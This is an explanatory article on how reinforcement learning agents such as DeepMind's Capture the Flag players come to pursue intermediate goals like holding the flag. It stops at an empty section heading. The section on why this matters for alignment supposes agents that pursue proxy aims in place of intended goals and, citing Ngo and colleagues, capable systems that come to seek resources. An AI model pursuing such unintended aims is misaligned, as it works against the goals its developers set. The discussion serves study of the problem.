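# How trained agents acquire intermediate goals: the example of carrying the flag

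## What is an intermediate goal, and how does the flag game work?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Often the reward that matters comes only with a final outcome, such as winning a game, while nearly everything the agent does concerns what happens before then. An intermediate goal is a state that comes before the final outcome and that the agent pursues, either on the way to the final reward or in place of it.

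Suppose that developers train an agent to play the team game Capture the Flag, rewarding it only for winning matches. After long training, it reliably runs to the enemy base, takes the flag and carries it home. An observer would naturally say that it wants the flag, but it is unclear in what sense, since the agent was never rewarded for having it. The flag may matter to the agent only as a step towards winning, or the agent might go on grabbing flags even in a match where doing so lost the game. An observer can't tell which is true from ordinary play, because grabbing the flag is usually a good way to win.

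### The rules

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) at the AI laboratory DeepMind trained agents to play the flag game in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams play for five minutes on a map that changes from match to match, with two players per team during training. Each team has a flag in its base, and the team with more captures at the end wins.

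To make a capture, a player picks up the flag at the opposing base by touching it, carries it back and runs into their own team's flag. This last step works only while their own flag is at its base. If an opponent has carried it off, or it is lying elsewhere on the map, the player can't score. Only captures decide the match, so holding the enemy flag without bringing it in doesn't change the score.

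Players can also tag opponents. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their own base after a delay, which is called respawning. If a player from the team that owns the dropped flag touches it, it goes straight home, but a player from the other team can pick it up and continue the capture. "Keeping a teammate alive" in this game therefore means keeping opponents from tagging them, and a team that fails to do so loses some seconds of that player's time and possibly a flag.

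Each agent sees only its own first-person view, including an on-screen display of flag status, and cannot send messages to its teammate. It has to infer much of the other useful information, such as where its teammate is, from what it has seen so far.

### Reward, return and value

A policy is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. The policy of DeepMind's agents was a neural network that took in a small image fifteen times a second and each time picked one of 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. For example, when the enemy flag comes into view, a good policy puts most of its probability on moving towards the flag, unless an opponent is in the way.

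The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. If only winning counts, the reward is 0 at every step but the last. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Jaderberg and colleagues set it to 0.99, which sounds close to no discounting at all. But at fifteen steps a second it adds up quickly. A capture one second away keeps about 86 per cent of its weight, and one ten seconds away about 22 per cent. A match lasts 4,500 steps, so a reward for winning that arrives at the final whistle has, at kick-off, a weight of roughly 2 in 100 billion billion. (DeepMind's agents in fact learned from more frequent rewards for game events, with weights selected for winning.)

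The value function is the agent's learned estimate of the return it will get from a given situation if it keeps following its current policy. In a simplified example with invented figures, the match ends at the first capture, the capturing side gets a reward of 1, and second attempts are ignored. An agent that is holding the flag five seconds from home, and succeeds four times out of five, has a value of 0.8 × 0.99⁷⁵, or about 0.38. An agent without the flag that needs ten seconds for the whole trip, and succeeds half the time, has a value of 0.5 × 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 0.11. Having the flag more than triples the value, although picking it up earned no reward. The estimate also depends on the policy, so an agent that only ran in circles with the flag would have a value near zero.

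The part of the agent that computes this estimate is called the critic. In DeepMind's agents, the policy and the value function are two outputs of one network. During training, the learning algorithm uses the critic's estimate as a baseline. It makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the estimate and less likely if they turned out worse. The critic isn't directly involved in choosing moves, so after training one could disconnect its output and the agent would play exactly as before.

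### Means, ends and proxies

An agent pursues something instrumentally when it pursues it as a means to something else, and terminally when it pursues it for its own sake. The difference shows when the means stops serving the end. If a team leads by ten captures with fifteen seconds left, the other side cannot catch up, so an agent that values the flag only as a means to winning has no more reason to fetch it. An agent that values holding the flag terminally still does. Similarly, protecting a teammate who is carrying the flag helps the team win, but an agent that valued guarding its teammate terminally would escort them even in a corner of the map where nothing was at stake.

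An agent could also be a mix of the two, valuing the flag somewhat for its own sake but valuing winning more. In most matches, these two goals would not conflict.

A proxy is a quantity that correlates with the final reward in training but may not elsewhere. The term describes how two quantities are related, not what an agent pursues. The number of seconds a team spends holding the enemy flag is a plausible proxy for winning, because teams that hold it a lot tend to capture it a lot. The correlation would break in matches where a team's own flag was nearly always missing. Developers may adopt a proxy on purpose by rewarding it. An agent may also come to pursue a proxy that nobody chose, because it went together with winning in every match the agent played.

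### Four places where "holding the flag" can sit

Much confusion about whether an agent "has the goal" of holding the flag comes from failing to distinguish four things: a reward for the flag, a value that rises when the agent has the flag, a representation of the flag, and an aim of getting the flag.

The reward is the easiest to inspect, since somebody wrote it down or a program stores it. Quake III Arena's default scoring gives a player 1 point for picking up the flag and 6 for capturing it, so an agent trained on those points gets a reward for the pick-up itself. Keeping a teammate untagged is not among the thirteen game events that Jaderberg and colleagues list as possible sources of reward, although the agent itself getting tagged is. DeepMind's plain-language account of the work, *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), says the agents' learned reward signal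 lets them "generate their own internal goals, such as capturing a flag". This describes a table of weights, one for each type of event, which the training process used to score the agents' play, though a reader could easily take it to be about what the trained agents want.

Value can rise when the agent picks up the flag even if the flag earns no reward, as in the toy case above. It can also fall when the agent is rewarded. Suppose that only pick-ups earn points. Just before the agent touches the flag, its value is high because it is about to earn a point. Just after, the value falls to what the agent can expect from later pick-ups. A critic's output can therefore fall at a rewarded event, so one cannot read either the reward or the value directly from the other.

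A representation of the flag is information inside the network about who has it. Researchers usually look for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from the network's internal activity. Jaderberg and colleagues used 200 yes-or-no questions about the state of the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and credited an agent with knowing the answer if a probe could recover it accurately enough. This is a reasonable definition of knowledge for their purpose, but it doesn't address whether the agent wants the flag. If a critic's estimate depends on the flag, the network must contain some information about it, but perhaps only as part of a general signal that things are going well, which also reflects a clear path home and two opponents waiting to respawn. A successful probe alone also doesn't show whether the policy uses the information that the probe recovers.

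Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, say that a policy plans towards its own goals when it regularly chooses its behaviour by predicting which options will lead to outcomes it favours. An earlier forum report with the same title contrasts this with following heuristics, where the network goes directly from a representation of the situation to an action, without representing the outcome. "Flag in view, go forward; flag in hand, turn for home" is one such heuristic. On familiar ground, it produces the same runs as a policy that compares routes by whether they end with the flag in hand. The forum report cites neurons in DeepMind's agents that respond to flag states, but says that in general little is known about how policies use such representations to choose actions. Its guess was that most policies at the time relied mainly on heuristics.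 Ngo and colleagues are more cautious, calling it an open question how much networks without a built-in planner plan implicitly.

The size of the gap between an aim and the other three depends on how the agent works inside. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, an agent that imagines many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and estimates the reward for each with a learned model. Those estimates guide what the agent does, so if they were too high for flags, the agent would chase flags. In an agent built like DeepMind's, the critic shapes the policy during training but doesn't affect its choices afterwards, so a critic that overrates the flag is at most a hint about the policy. Getting from a representation to an aim has also proved difficult in practice. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a preliminary attempt to locate and redirect the goals of a small agent.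 The researchers found no goal-directed reasoning that could be given a new target, only reflexes specific to particular goals, which they could partly redirect.

It seems best to use "want" only for the aim. In this sense, an agent wants the flag if it takes a course of action partly because it predicts that doing so will get it the flag. This definition leaves open whether the agent wants the flag instrumentally or terminally, and neither the reward table nor a probe for flag possession can answer that question.

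### Why the difference matters for alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them, and what could fix an unwanted goal depends on where the fault lies. If the reward is wrong, which is a problem of outer alignment, developers can rewrite it and train again. If the reward was right but the agent picked up an aim that merely went along with it, the problem is one of inner alignment. There is then nothing in the reward to correct, and good results in training do not show that the agent has the intended goal, because the unwanted aim produced those results too. Writers draw the line between the two problems in slightly different places. *The technical alignment problem*, part of an introduction to safety for brain-like AI, places inner alignment in the value function, which should estimate a plan's worth in agreement with its eventual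 reward. Ngo and colleagues place it in the goals that the policy represents. These accounts are nearly equivalent for a system that chooses plans by their estimated value, but they differ for an agent that does not use its critic during play. Ngo and colleagues point out that when a planning agent is wrong about what is rewarding, a better model of the world can make matters worse, since the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong thing. An agent that wanted flags and not wins would collect more flags if it knew the map better. In a game, it would lose a few matches as a result. Ngo and colleagues are concerned with much more capable systems and with aims such as acquiring resources, which help with so many tasks that training could reward them repeatedly.

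## Why does carrying the flag help an agent that is rewarded for winning?

If only the result of a match is rewarded, an agent that has taken 4,500 actions gets a single reward for all of them. It may have won because of a short cut it took with the flag in the second minute, or its teammate may have made every capture while it wandered about and contributed nothing. To improve the agent, the learning algorithm has to favour the actions that helped over those that didn't.

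Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Minsky (1961) observed in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as estimating, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. This is hard when rewards arrive late, because by then it is difficult to tell whether luck or good decisions produced the result. The survey does not cover the problem of deciding which of several agents deserves the credit, but that problem also arises in the flag game, since a win counts equally for both teammates.

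The crudest way to learn from match results is to credit every action in a won match and blame every action in a lost one. This can work given enough matches, because helpful actions occur slightly more often in wins than in losses. But a single good action barely affects the result, and everything else in the match adds noise. When Jaderberg and colleagues gave an agent +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end, it learned nothing. Discounting probably contributed, since it gives the final result almost no weight in the opening minutes.

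A better measure of credit compares an action with what the agent would usually do. The advantage of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes the action now and then plays as usual, minus the value of its current situation. An action can be part of perfect play and still have an advantage of zero. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of a task in which the first move settles the result. Every later move is optimal because no alternative would do better, but none of them affects the result. Likewise, a flag run in the last seconds of a match that is already decided has an advantage of zero.

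### How value moves backwards from a win

To compute advantages, the agent needs good estimates of value, and learning these from final results alone would be slow. Temporal-difference learning instead corrects each estimate using the next one. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the method its first formal theory, although a checkers program had used a version of it in 1959. Sutton gives the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If she says 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday, she can immediately raise her forecast for days like Monday. Had she waited for the outcome, she would have learned nothing until Saturday, and a dry Saturday would then have lowered that forecast.

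*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the simplest form of the rule:

V(S) ← V(S) + α [R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

Here V(S) is the estimated value of the current situation, S′ is the situation one step later, R is the reward received in between, and γ is the discount factor. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in square brackets, called the temporal-difference error, is the reward the agent just received plus the discounted reward it now expects, minus the reward it expected before. This error can be positive even when R is zero, so the agent can learn from an event that brings no reward. In an agent with a critic, the same error can also train the policy.

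Suppose every run has the same three stages: the agent reaches the enemy base, then holds the flag, then arrives home with it and makes a capture worth 1. All estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and there is no discounting. After the first run, only the estimate for arriving home has changed, from 0 to 0.5. On the second run, the estimate for holding the flag rises to 0.25, because the next stage, arriving home, now has some value. The estimate for reaching the enemy base stays at 0 until the third run, when it becomes 0.125. By then the estimate for holding the flag is 0.5 and the estimate for arriving home is 0.875. With more runs, all three approach 1, because every run in this example ends in a capture.

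With the one-step rule, value therefore spreads back only one step per repetition, as Sutton points out. At fifteen steps a second, a ten-second flag run has 150 steps, so the first step's value would stay at zero until the agent had made the same run about 150 times. Sutton's more general method, TD(λ), also uses each error to correct earlier predictions, with a weight of λ for one step back, λ² for two steps back and so on. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step rule, and setting it to 1 produces the same total changes as waiting for the outcome. Jaderberg and colleagues also used a multi-step method, on stretches of 100 steps, or a little under seven seconds of play.

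Sutton tested the idea on a random walk, in which a marker starts in the middle of five positions and moves left or right with equal chance until it leaves at one end. The learner estimates, for each position, the chance that the marker will leave on the right. Over 100 training sets of ten walks each, learning from the final outcome gave the worst estimates. The one-step rule did best when the learner went over the same ten walks until its estimates settled. With a single pass, the best λ was about 0.3, partly because the one-step rule carries value back so slowly. This problem is much simpler than training a neural network on images, but it shows that the final outcome isn't always the best thing to learn from.

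Luck can make the result of a single game misleading. In Sutton's example, a player goes from an unfamiliar board position to one that experience has shown to lose nine times out of ten, then wins anyway. Judged by the result, the unfamiliar position looks like a winning one. Temporal-difference learning instead gives it a low value because it led to a position that usually loses. Similarly, an agent that carries the flag into a crowd of opponents and happens to get through shouldn't conclude that crowds are safe.

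The method can also produce wrong estimates. Suppose the bad position always leads to a win when the player reaches it from the unfamiliar one. The learner keeps a single estimate for the bad position, averaged over all the ways of reaching it, so the estimate it passes back to the unfamiliar position is too low. Sutton calls this an odd case, but a similar one matters below, where strong and weak teams share one estimate.

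### An invented example: the flag and the teammate

Suppose the agent's reward for a round is 1 if it captures the flag and 0 if it loses the flag, with no discounting and no other rewards. Once the agent has the flag, each step (say, a few seconds of play) has one of four results, whose probabilities depend on whether its teammate is in play or waiting to respawn.

| What happens in a step | Teammate in play | Teammate out |
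|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| The agent loses the flag | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The teammate's status changes | 0.2 (opponents tag the teammate) | 0.25 (the teammate returns) |
| Nothing changes | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Write V₁ for the value of holding the flag with the teammate in play, and V₂ for the value of holding it with the teammate out. Each value is the average of what can come next:

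V₁ = 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × V₂ + 0.4 × V₁

V₂ = 0.15 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.25 × V₁ + 0.3 × V₂

The first equation simplifies to V₁ = 0.5 + V₂/3. Substituting this into the second gives V₂ ≈ 0.45, so V₁ ≈ 0.65. Because the reward is 1 for a capture and 0 for everything else, these values are also the chances that the round ends in a capture.

Now suppose that the agent picks up the flag in half of all rounds, always with its teammate in play, and that the other rounds pay nothing. The value before the pick-up is then half of 0.65, or about 0.32. With these estimates in place, the events of a round produce the following learning signals:

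| Event | Reward | Value before | Value after | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picks up the flag | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 | +0.32 |
| Opponents tag the teammate | 0 | 0.65 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| The teammate returns | 0 | 0.45 | 0.65 | +0.20 |
| The agent captures, teammate in play | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | +0.35 |
| The agent loses the flag, teammate in play | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.65 |

Picking up the flag earns no reward, yet it produces nearly as large a signal as the capture. Losing the teammate produces a negative signal, although no reward is defined in terms of the teammate. (The signals are calculated from the unrounded values.)

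These signals can teach the agent to go for the flag. Suppose that it starts half its rounds by charging at the enemy base and half by hanging back, and that it gets the flag 70 per cent of the time when it charges and 30 per cent of the time when it hangs back. Charging is worth 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.45, which is 0.13 more than the value before the pick-up. Hanging back is worth 0.13 less than that value. So the learning algorithm makes charging more likely, and it can do this at the moment of the pick-up, before the round's outcome is known.

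As the agent improves, the signal at the pick-up shrinks. If the agent always charges, the value before the pick-up rises to 0.45, and the pick-up adds only about 0.19. If it got the flag in every round, the pick-up would add nothing, though the flag would be as useful as before. The size of the signal depends on how much better things turned out than the agent expected, so a small signal doesn't mean the event is unimportant.

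The example also shows when guarding the teammate is worthwhile. Suppose that staying close to the teammate for one step while carrying the flag cuts the chance of a tag from 0.2 to 0.1 and makes it more likely that nothing changes. This is worth 0.1 × 0.20, or about 0.02. But staying close may slow the run home, and the agent loses 0.0035 for each percentage point of capture chance that it postpones. Guarding the teammate is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the 30 per cent chance of a capture by less than about six percentage points. An agent that had learned these values well would guard its teammate in some situations and leave them behind in others.

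A chess player who wants only to win likewise cares about protecting the queen only insofar as this helps them win, as Van Roy (2025) notes in *Reward Learning*. The player's reward can be written as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position, however many queens are on the board. In the flag example, the value of the flag comes entirely from the captures that follow it. If captures became impossible, both equations would give zero, but a critic trained before the change would still give 0.65 until new experience corrected it.

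The critics in DeepMind's agents estimated future internal reward rather than the chance of winning, but value moves back from a rewarded event to the steps before it in the same way.

### When the flag only goes along with winning

In the example above, carrying the flag is useful because the agent can't score without it. But carrying the flag might also have a high estimated value because teams that would have won anyway tend to hold it.

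Imagine, in a second invented example, a version of the game in which tags decide the match and the flag does nothing. Half of the teams are strong. Strong teams control the map, so they hold the flag in 80 per cent of their matches, and they win 80 per cent of their matches whether they hold it or not. Weak teams hold it in 20 per cent of their matches and win 20 per cent, again regardless of the flag. Over 100 matches for each kind of team, the numbers come out as follows:

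| | Matches with the flag | Wins | Matches without the flag | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong teams | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Weak teams | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| All teams | 100 | 68 | 100 | 32 |

A team with the flag wins 68 per cent of the time and a team without it wins 32 per cent, but taking the flag away from every team would not change any result. Being stronger makes a team more likely both to hold the flag and to win, so strength is a confounder.

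A critic that received information about the flag but not about the team's strength would learn these averages. Its estimate would be 0.5 at the start of a match and would jump to 0.68 when the team took the flag. The increase of 0.18 would look just like the signal for a useful pick-up, and it would push the policy towards taking the flag. The estimate is accurate as a prediction, since teams with the flag win 68 per cent of these matches, but the learning algorithm wrongly treats the increase as the effect of taking the flag.

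Confounding can even hide a harmful effect. Suppose holding the flag lowers every team's chance of winning by five percentage points, because the carrier is easier to spot. Teams with the flag would still win 63 per cent of their matches, compared with 32 per cent for teams without it.

### What exploration and a good critic can correct

Agents explore by sometimes taking actions other than the one that looks best. Jaderberg and colleagues' training included an entropy term, which keeps the policy from settling too early on a single action. Exploration helps with confounding because it is a little like a randomised trial. If a coin toss decides whether an agent tries for the flag, strong and weak teams try equally often, so it is fair to compare trying with not trying.

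However, teams have to be compared by whether they tried to get the flag, rather than by whether they got it. Suppose a coin toss sends half of all teams after the flag, and strong teams get it in 90 per cent of their attempts and weak teams in 30 per cent. The teams that tried win half of their matches, and so do the teams that didn't, which correctly shows that trying makes no difference. But the teams that got the flag win 65 per cent of their matches, and the rest only about 44 per cent, because strong teams are more likely to get the flag when they try, even though exploration by coin toss makes them no more likely to try.

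The effect of this error therefore depends on the learning signal. An algorithm that evaluates each attempt by the final result of the match avoids the error on average, because of the randomness in the agent's own choices, but it needs many matches to average out the luck. Temporal-difference learning is faster because it uses the critic's estimate just after the pick-up, which removes much of the luck but brings in any confounding in the estimate. Multi-step methods lie in between, since they count more of what actually happened before they rely on the critic.

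The problem goes away if the critic's input shows how strong the team is. The critic then estimates 0.8 for a strong team and 0.2 for a weak one, with or without the flag, so picking up the flag doesn't change the estimate and produces no signal. To learn this, the critic needs some matches in which strong teams lack the flag and weak teams have it, and exploration can produce more of these. In a real game, the agent isn't told how strong its team is and has to infer it, for example from how often its teammate has had to respawn. Memory can therefore make a critic less confounded as well as more accurate.

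The choice of opponents can help too. Jaderberg and colleagues favoured players of similar skill when they set up training matches, so that the outcome would be uncertain enough to learn from. This should also have weakened the confounding, because differences in strength affect the result less when the teams are evenly matched.

Pignatelli and colleagues warn against treating learned values as causal. They describe action values, the expected returns for taking particular actions, as measures of statistical correlation, which are enough for choosing good actions in a fixed task but can fail when the environment changes. Measures of causal influence would be more robust, but they are much harder to learn from experience. The warning seems right for a critic that lacks important information, but it is too strong when the critic's input includes everything that affects both the agent's choice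 and the outcome, and the agent has tried each action often enough. In that ideal case, the difference between two action values is also the effect of choosing one action over the other.

In ordinary Capture the Flag, carrying the flag must have some causal effect on winning, because there is no other way to score. Confounding can still distort the estimated size of that effect. Strong teams hold the flag more often, so a poor critic could attribute to the flag some of the wins that good aim or a good teammate produced.

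Some of these errors shrink as the agent acts on them. In the version where the flag does nothing, agents on weak teams that overrated it would take it more often. Once they held it in 80 per cent of their matches, as strong teams do, teams would win half the time with or without the flag, and the false signal would vanish. If holding the flag did harm, teams would then win 45 per cent of matches with it and 50 per cent without it, so the signal would turn negative and the agents would start to unlearn the habit. But if the flag is useless and harmless to fetch, the agents get no learning signal to stop, and they may go on collecting it.

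## What did DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents learn?

DeepMind's agents received a reward for picking up the flag during training, so they did not have to work out from match results that it is useful. They never received a direct reward for keeping a teammate in play, so the study provides different evidence about these two intermediate goals.

### The study and its two versions

In a 2018 preprint, Jaderberg and colleagues described 30 agents that learned by playing with and against one another. Each agent trained for two billion steps, or about 450,000 matches, which is comparable to four years of game play, according to PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games*. *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) is the peer-reviewed version, published in *Science*.

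The agents played in a tournament with 40 people experienced in first-person games, on maps new to both the people and the agents. Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per match than teams of two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won only 5 per cent of the time. In their plain-language account of the *Science* version, Jaderberg and colleagues add that players rated the agents as more collaborative than the human participants. Players could judge only how their teammates behaved, so we can't infer from the rating whether an agent valued its teammate.

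The numbers of agents, training matches and human players are the same in the preprint and in the 2019 account. The win rates for professional games testers differ, but they are for different agents. In the preprint, two testers won 25 per cent of their matches against the original agents. In the 2019 account, testers won 30 per cent against agents that DeepMind had trained to see the game with a delay of 267 milliseconds, roughly a human player's reaction time. The original agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people. They are unlikely to have won on speed alone, though, since even strong human players beat the delayed agents only 21 per cent of the time.

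The testers learned to beat the agents on a map that stayed the same from match to match. They studied and mapped the agents' favourite routes, planned captures that avoided those routes, and were winning consistently after six hours. When the map changed every match, they could no longer find a reliable strategy and won 25 per cent of the time, as noted above. The agents evidently had predictable habits on the fixed map. This is only weak evidence that they relied on heuristics, because an agent that planned its routes could be just as predictable if it always planned in the same way.

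### Two levels of training

At the lower level, each agent learned by reinforcement learning from its own internal reward. Whenever one of thirteen game events occurred, the training program looked up the agent's weight for that event in a table and gave the agent that number as its reward. The learning algorithm then adjusted the policy to increase

J_inner = the expected value of w(ρ₀) + γw(ρ₁) + γ²w(ρ₂) + …

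Here ρₜ is the event (if any) at step t, w(ρₜ) is the agent's weight for that event, and γ is the discount factor. The formula has no term for winning.

Winning came in at the upper level, which selected the weights to increase

J_outer = the probability that the agent's team wins, once the agent has trained on the weights w

Jaderberg and colleagues used population-based training, in which weaker agents copy stronger ones. From time to time, the program compared two agents, using their skill ratings to estimate how often a team of two copies of the first would beat a team of two copies of the second. If the difference was large enough, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's policy, reward weights and training settings, such as the learning rate. (The preprint gives a threshold of 70 per cent but doesn't make it quite clear whose chances this refers to.) The program then changed each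 copied reward weight and training setting with a probability of 5 per cent, raising or lowering it by a fifth. The agent played at least 1,000 matches before the next change, so that its policy had time to adapt.

Selection of this kind provides some protection against bad proxies. If an agent's weight for picking up the flag is so high that it grabs flags without bringing them home, it will lose matches and eventually copy the weights of an agent that wins more. But selection can only act on differences that affect results in training. If an agent collects flags when the match is already decided, the result doesn't change, so there is no selection against the habit.

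According to the 2019 account, the agents learned from "a single reinforcement signal per match: whether their team won or not". This could mislead, because it describes only the upper of the two levels. The policy itself learned from a stream of rewards for events during the match.

### The thirteen rewarded events

The next table lists the events from the agent's point of view. The second column shows the points that Quake III Arena gives by default, which DeepMind used to train some agents for comparison. The third shows whether the main agents started with a positive or negative weight for each event. The size of each starting weight was random, between 0.1 and 10.

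| Event | Quake's default points | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| I captured the flag | 6 | positive |
| I picked up the flag | 1 | positive |
| I returned the flag | 1 | positive |
| My teammate captured the flag | 5 | positive |
| My teammate picked up the flag | 0 | positive |
| My teammate returned the flag | 0 | positive |
| I tagged an opponent who had the flag | 2 | positive |
| I tagged an opponent who did not have the flag | 1 | positive |
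| Opponents tagged me while I had the flag | 0 | negative |
| Opponents tagged me while I did not have the flag | 0 | negative |
| Opponents captured the flag | 0 | negative |
| Opponents picked up the flag | 0 | negative |
| Opponents returned the flag | 0 | negative |

Under Quake's point system, an agent never loses points, even when the other team captures the flag. But DeepMind's main agents could learn from bad events as well as good ones.

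People chose the signs in the third column. Each later change in population-based training multiplied a weight by 0.8 or 1.2, which could shrink a reward but not turn it into a penalty, so picking up the flag was always rewarded. A trained agent may go for the flag because pick-ups were rewarded, because captures were rewarded and value moved back from them to the pick-up, or for both reasons. An observer can't tell which by watching the agent play.

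The table has no event for an opponent tagging the agent's teammate, so the critic could learn the teammate's value only from the events that follow, as in the invented example above. For instance, if the teammate was carrying the flag when tagged and an opponent then returns it, the agent receives a penalty for the return.

Keeping a teammate in play is thus a clearer example of an intermediate goal than holding the flag, because training could teach it only as a means. But it is harder to detect in behaviour, because some actions that look like protection were directly rewarded. An agent that tags an opponent chasing its teammate earns the same reward as it would if the teammate were across the map. To show that the agent was protecting its teammate, one would need to see it give up something for the teammate's safety, such as an easier tag elsewhere.

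### Why the match result alone taught nothing

The comparison agent that played against copies of itself, with the match result as its only reward, never became noticeably better than an agent that acts at random.

The discount accounts for much of the difficulty, and not only in the opening minutes. A minute before the end, a reward at the final whistle has a weight of only about 1 in 8,500. With twenty seconds to go, the weight is about 0.05, so the correct values for a team certain to win and a team certain to lose are 0.05 and −0.05. A minute before the end, those values differ only in the fourth decimal place. A flag run in the second minute would therefore produce practically no learning signal, even if the critic were perfect.

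Events in the last few seconds have more effect on the result, but by then one team is often too far ahead for them to matter. Early in training there was probably another problem, because agents that move at random seldom complete a capture. Most of their matches would end in a scoreless draw and bring no reward.

Another comparison agent had the same network and also played against copies of itself, but received Quake's default points. It learned, but its skill levelled off below that of strong human players. The main agents passed that level after about 180,000 matches. Since these two comparison agents differed only in their reward, the reward explains why one learned and the other didn't.

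The experiments show that under this discount, the agents needed a more frequent reward than the match result. They leave open whether an agent could learn to go for the flag without a reward for picking it up, because every agent in the study that learned to play well had some such reward. Jaderberg and colleagues did not report an agent that was rewarded for captures but not for pick-ups. They also did not report a run with a result-only reward and a weaker discount. A discount factor of about 0.99985 would have preserved half of the final reward's weight at the start of the match, although the agent would still have had to work out which of its thousands of actions had contributed to the result.

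### How the reward weights changed

Early in training, the agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell relative to the others, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. The preprint plots the history of only these three weights.

This finding is about the reward, the first of the four places where "holding the flag" can appear. A natural explanation is that the reward for pick-ups helps most early in training. An untrained agent may pick up the flag by accident long before it captures one, so rewarding the pick-up gives it something to learn from. Once it captures flags regularly, the critic can predict a capture as soon as the agent has the flag, so the extra reward becomes less necessary. It may even do harm if it draws the agent away from defending its base.

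Some of the change could be due to chance, though. Since an agent had to play 1,000 matches between changes, any line of descent went through at most 450 rounds. With a 5 per cent chance of changing in each round, a particular weight would change about 22 times. Even without selection, that many random steps of a fifth up or down would typically move a weight by a factor of about two. Agents also copied weights along with policies, so if a very skilful agent happened to have a low weight for pick-ups, that weight would spread through the group even if it had contributed nothing to the agent's skill. Jaderberg and colleagues list the greedy nature of this selection among the method's limitations.

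There is better evidence that the selected weights as a whole were useful. Jaderberg and colleagues trained two groups of agents with the same simpler network and the same population method, one on Quake's points and the other on selected weights. In a test without opponents, described below, the agents trained on selected weights scored 23 flags per match, compared with 14 for those trained on Quake's points. But this comparison doesn't show which of the thirteen weights accounted for the difference.

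The weight for pick-ups determined how strongly training reinforced them. By the time it fell, the agents had already learned to fetch flags, and fetching them was still the only way to score. The lower weight therefore doesn't imply that the agents wanted the flag less.

### What the network represented

Jaderberg and colleagues probed the network with 40 questions about the game, each asked about five points in time: the present, two moments in the past and two in the future. For example, they asked whether the agent had the flag a moment ago, has it now or will have it soon. For each of the resulting 200 questions, they trained a logistic regression, a simple kind of linear probe, to predict the answer from the activity of the network's memory units. They used 4.5 million game situations and tested each probe on matches that were not in its training data.

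The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen moment when the answer to its question is yes above one when the answer is no, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The main agent's probe scored 91 per cent on whether both flags were lying loose on the map, compared with 70 per cent for the self-play agent trained on Quake's points.

These results concern what the network represents, and they are impressive because nobody trained it to answer the questions. Some questions were easier than others, though. The agent's screen shows the status of the flags, and the network receives its previous reward as an input, so it gets a signal when it picks up a flag. The agent could represent information about the flag partly because its inputs supplied that information directly. This can't be the whole explanation, since the comparison agent saw the same display and its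 probe did much worse on the loose flags. Other questions, such as whether the agent had seen its teammate recently, require memory.

The agent first learned about its own base, then the opponents' base, then picking up the flag. Knowledge about tagging and the teammate's situation came later. No event rewarded keeping the teammate in play, which could help explain why knowledge of the teammate came late. But direct reward can't be the only thing that determines the order, because tags were rewarded from the start and knowledge about them came late too. How soon the information becomes useful probably also matters, since an agent that can't find either base has little use for knowing where its teammate is.

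The researchers also found single neurons that tracked one fact about the game almost perfectly. The best known was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After about 45,000 matches, the network represented this fact across many neurons. By about 200,000 matches, one neuron was enough. For each fact, the researchers looked for the neuron whose activity, compared with a single threshold, best predicted whether the fact was true. They counted the neuron only if it was right more than 97 per cent of the time over 100 matches. The main agent had four such neurons, including the one for the teammate and another that was active when the other team had taken the agent's flag. The self-play agent trained on Quake's points had two.

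The teammate neuron tracks whether the teammate has the flag, not whether the teammate is in play, so it doesn't show that the agent cared about its teammate. The agent had direct reasons to track the flag, because it earned a reward when its teammate captured it and because there is no point in running to the enemy base for a flag that has already gone. The policy could have used the neuron to protect the carrier, go home to clear the way, or wait for the next flag, but finding the neuron doesn't settle which.

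### What the critic responded to

Jaderberg and colleagues also measured how much a small change to each part of the image would change the value function's estimate of future reward. The estimate was sensitive to the flag, other players and the information on the screen, though which objects mattered depended on the situation.

This bears on value, the second of the four places. It shows that the flag affected how much reward the critic expected, as one would predict for an agent rewarded for flag events. The measure gives the size of the effect but not its direction, so the critic could have expected more reward on seeing the flag, or less, for instance because an opponent was carrying it away. And since the critic doesn't choose actions in this design, even a clear rise in value at the sight of the flag wouldn't show how the policy chooses them.

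### How the agents' behaviour changed

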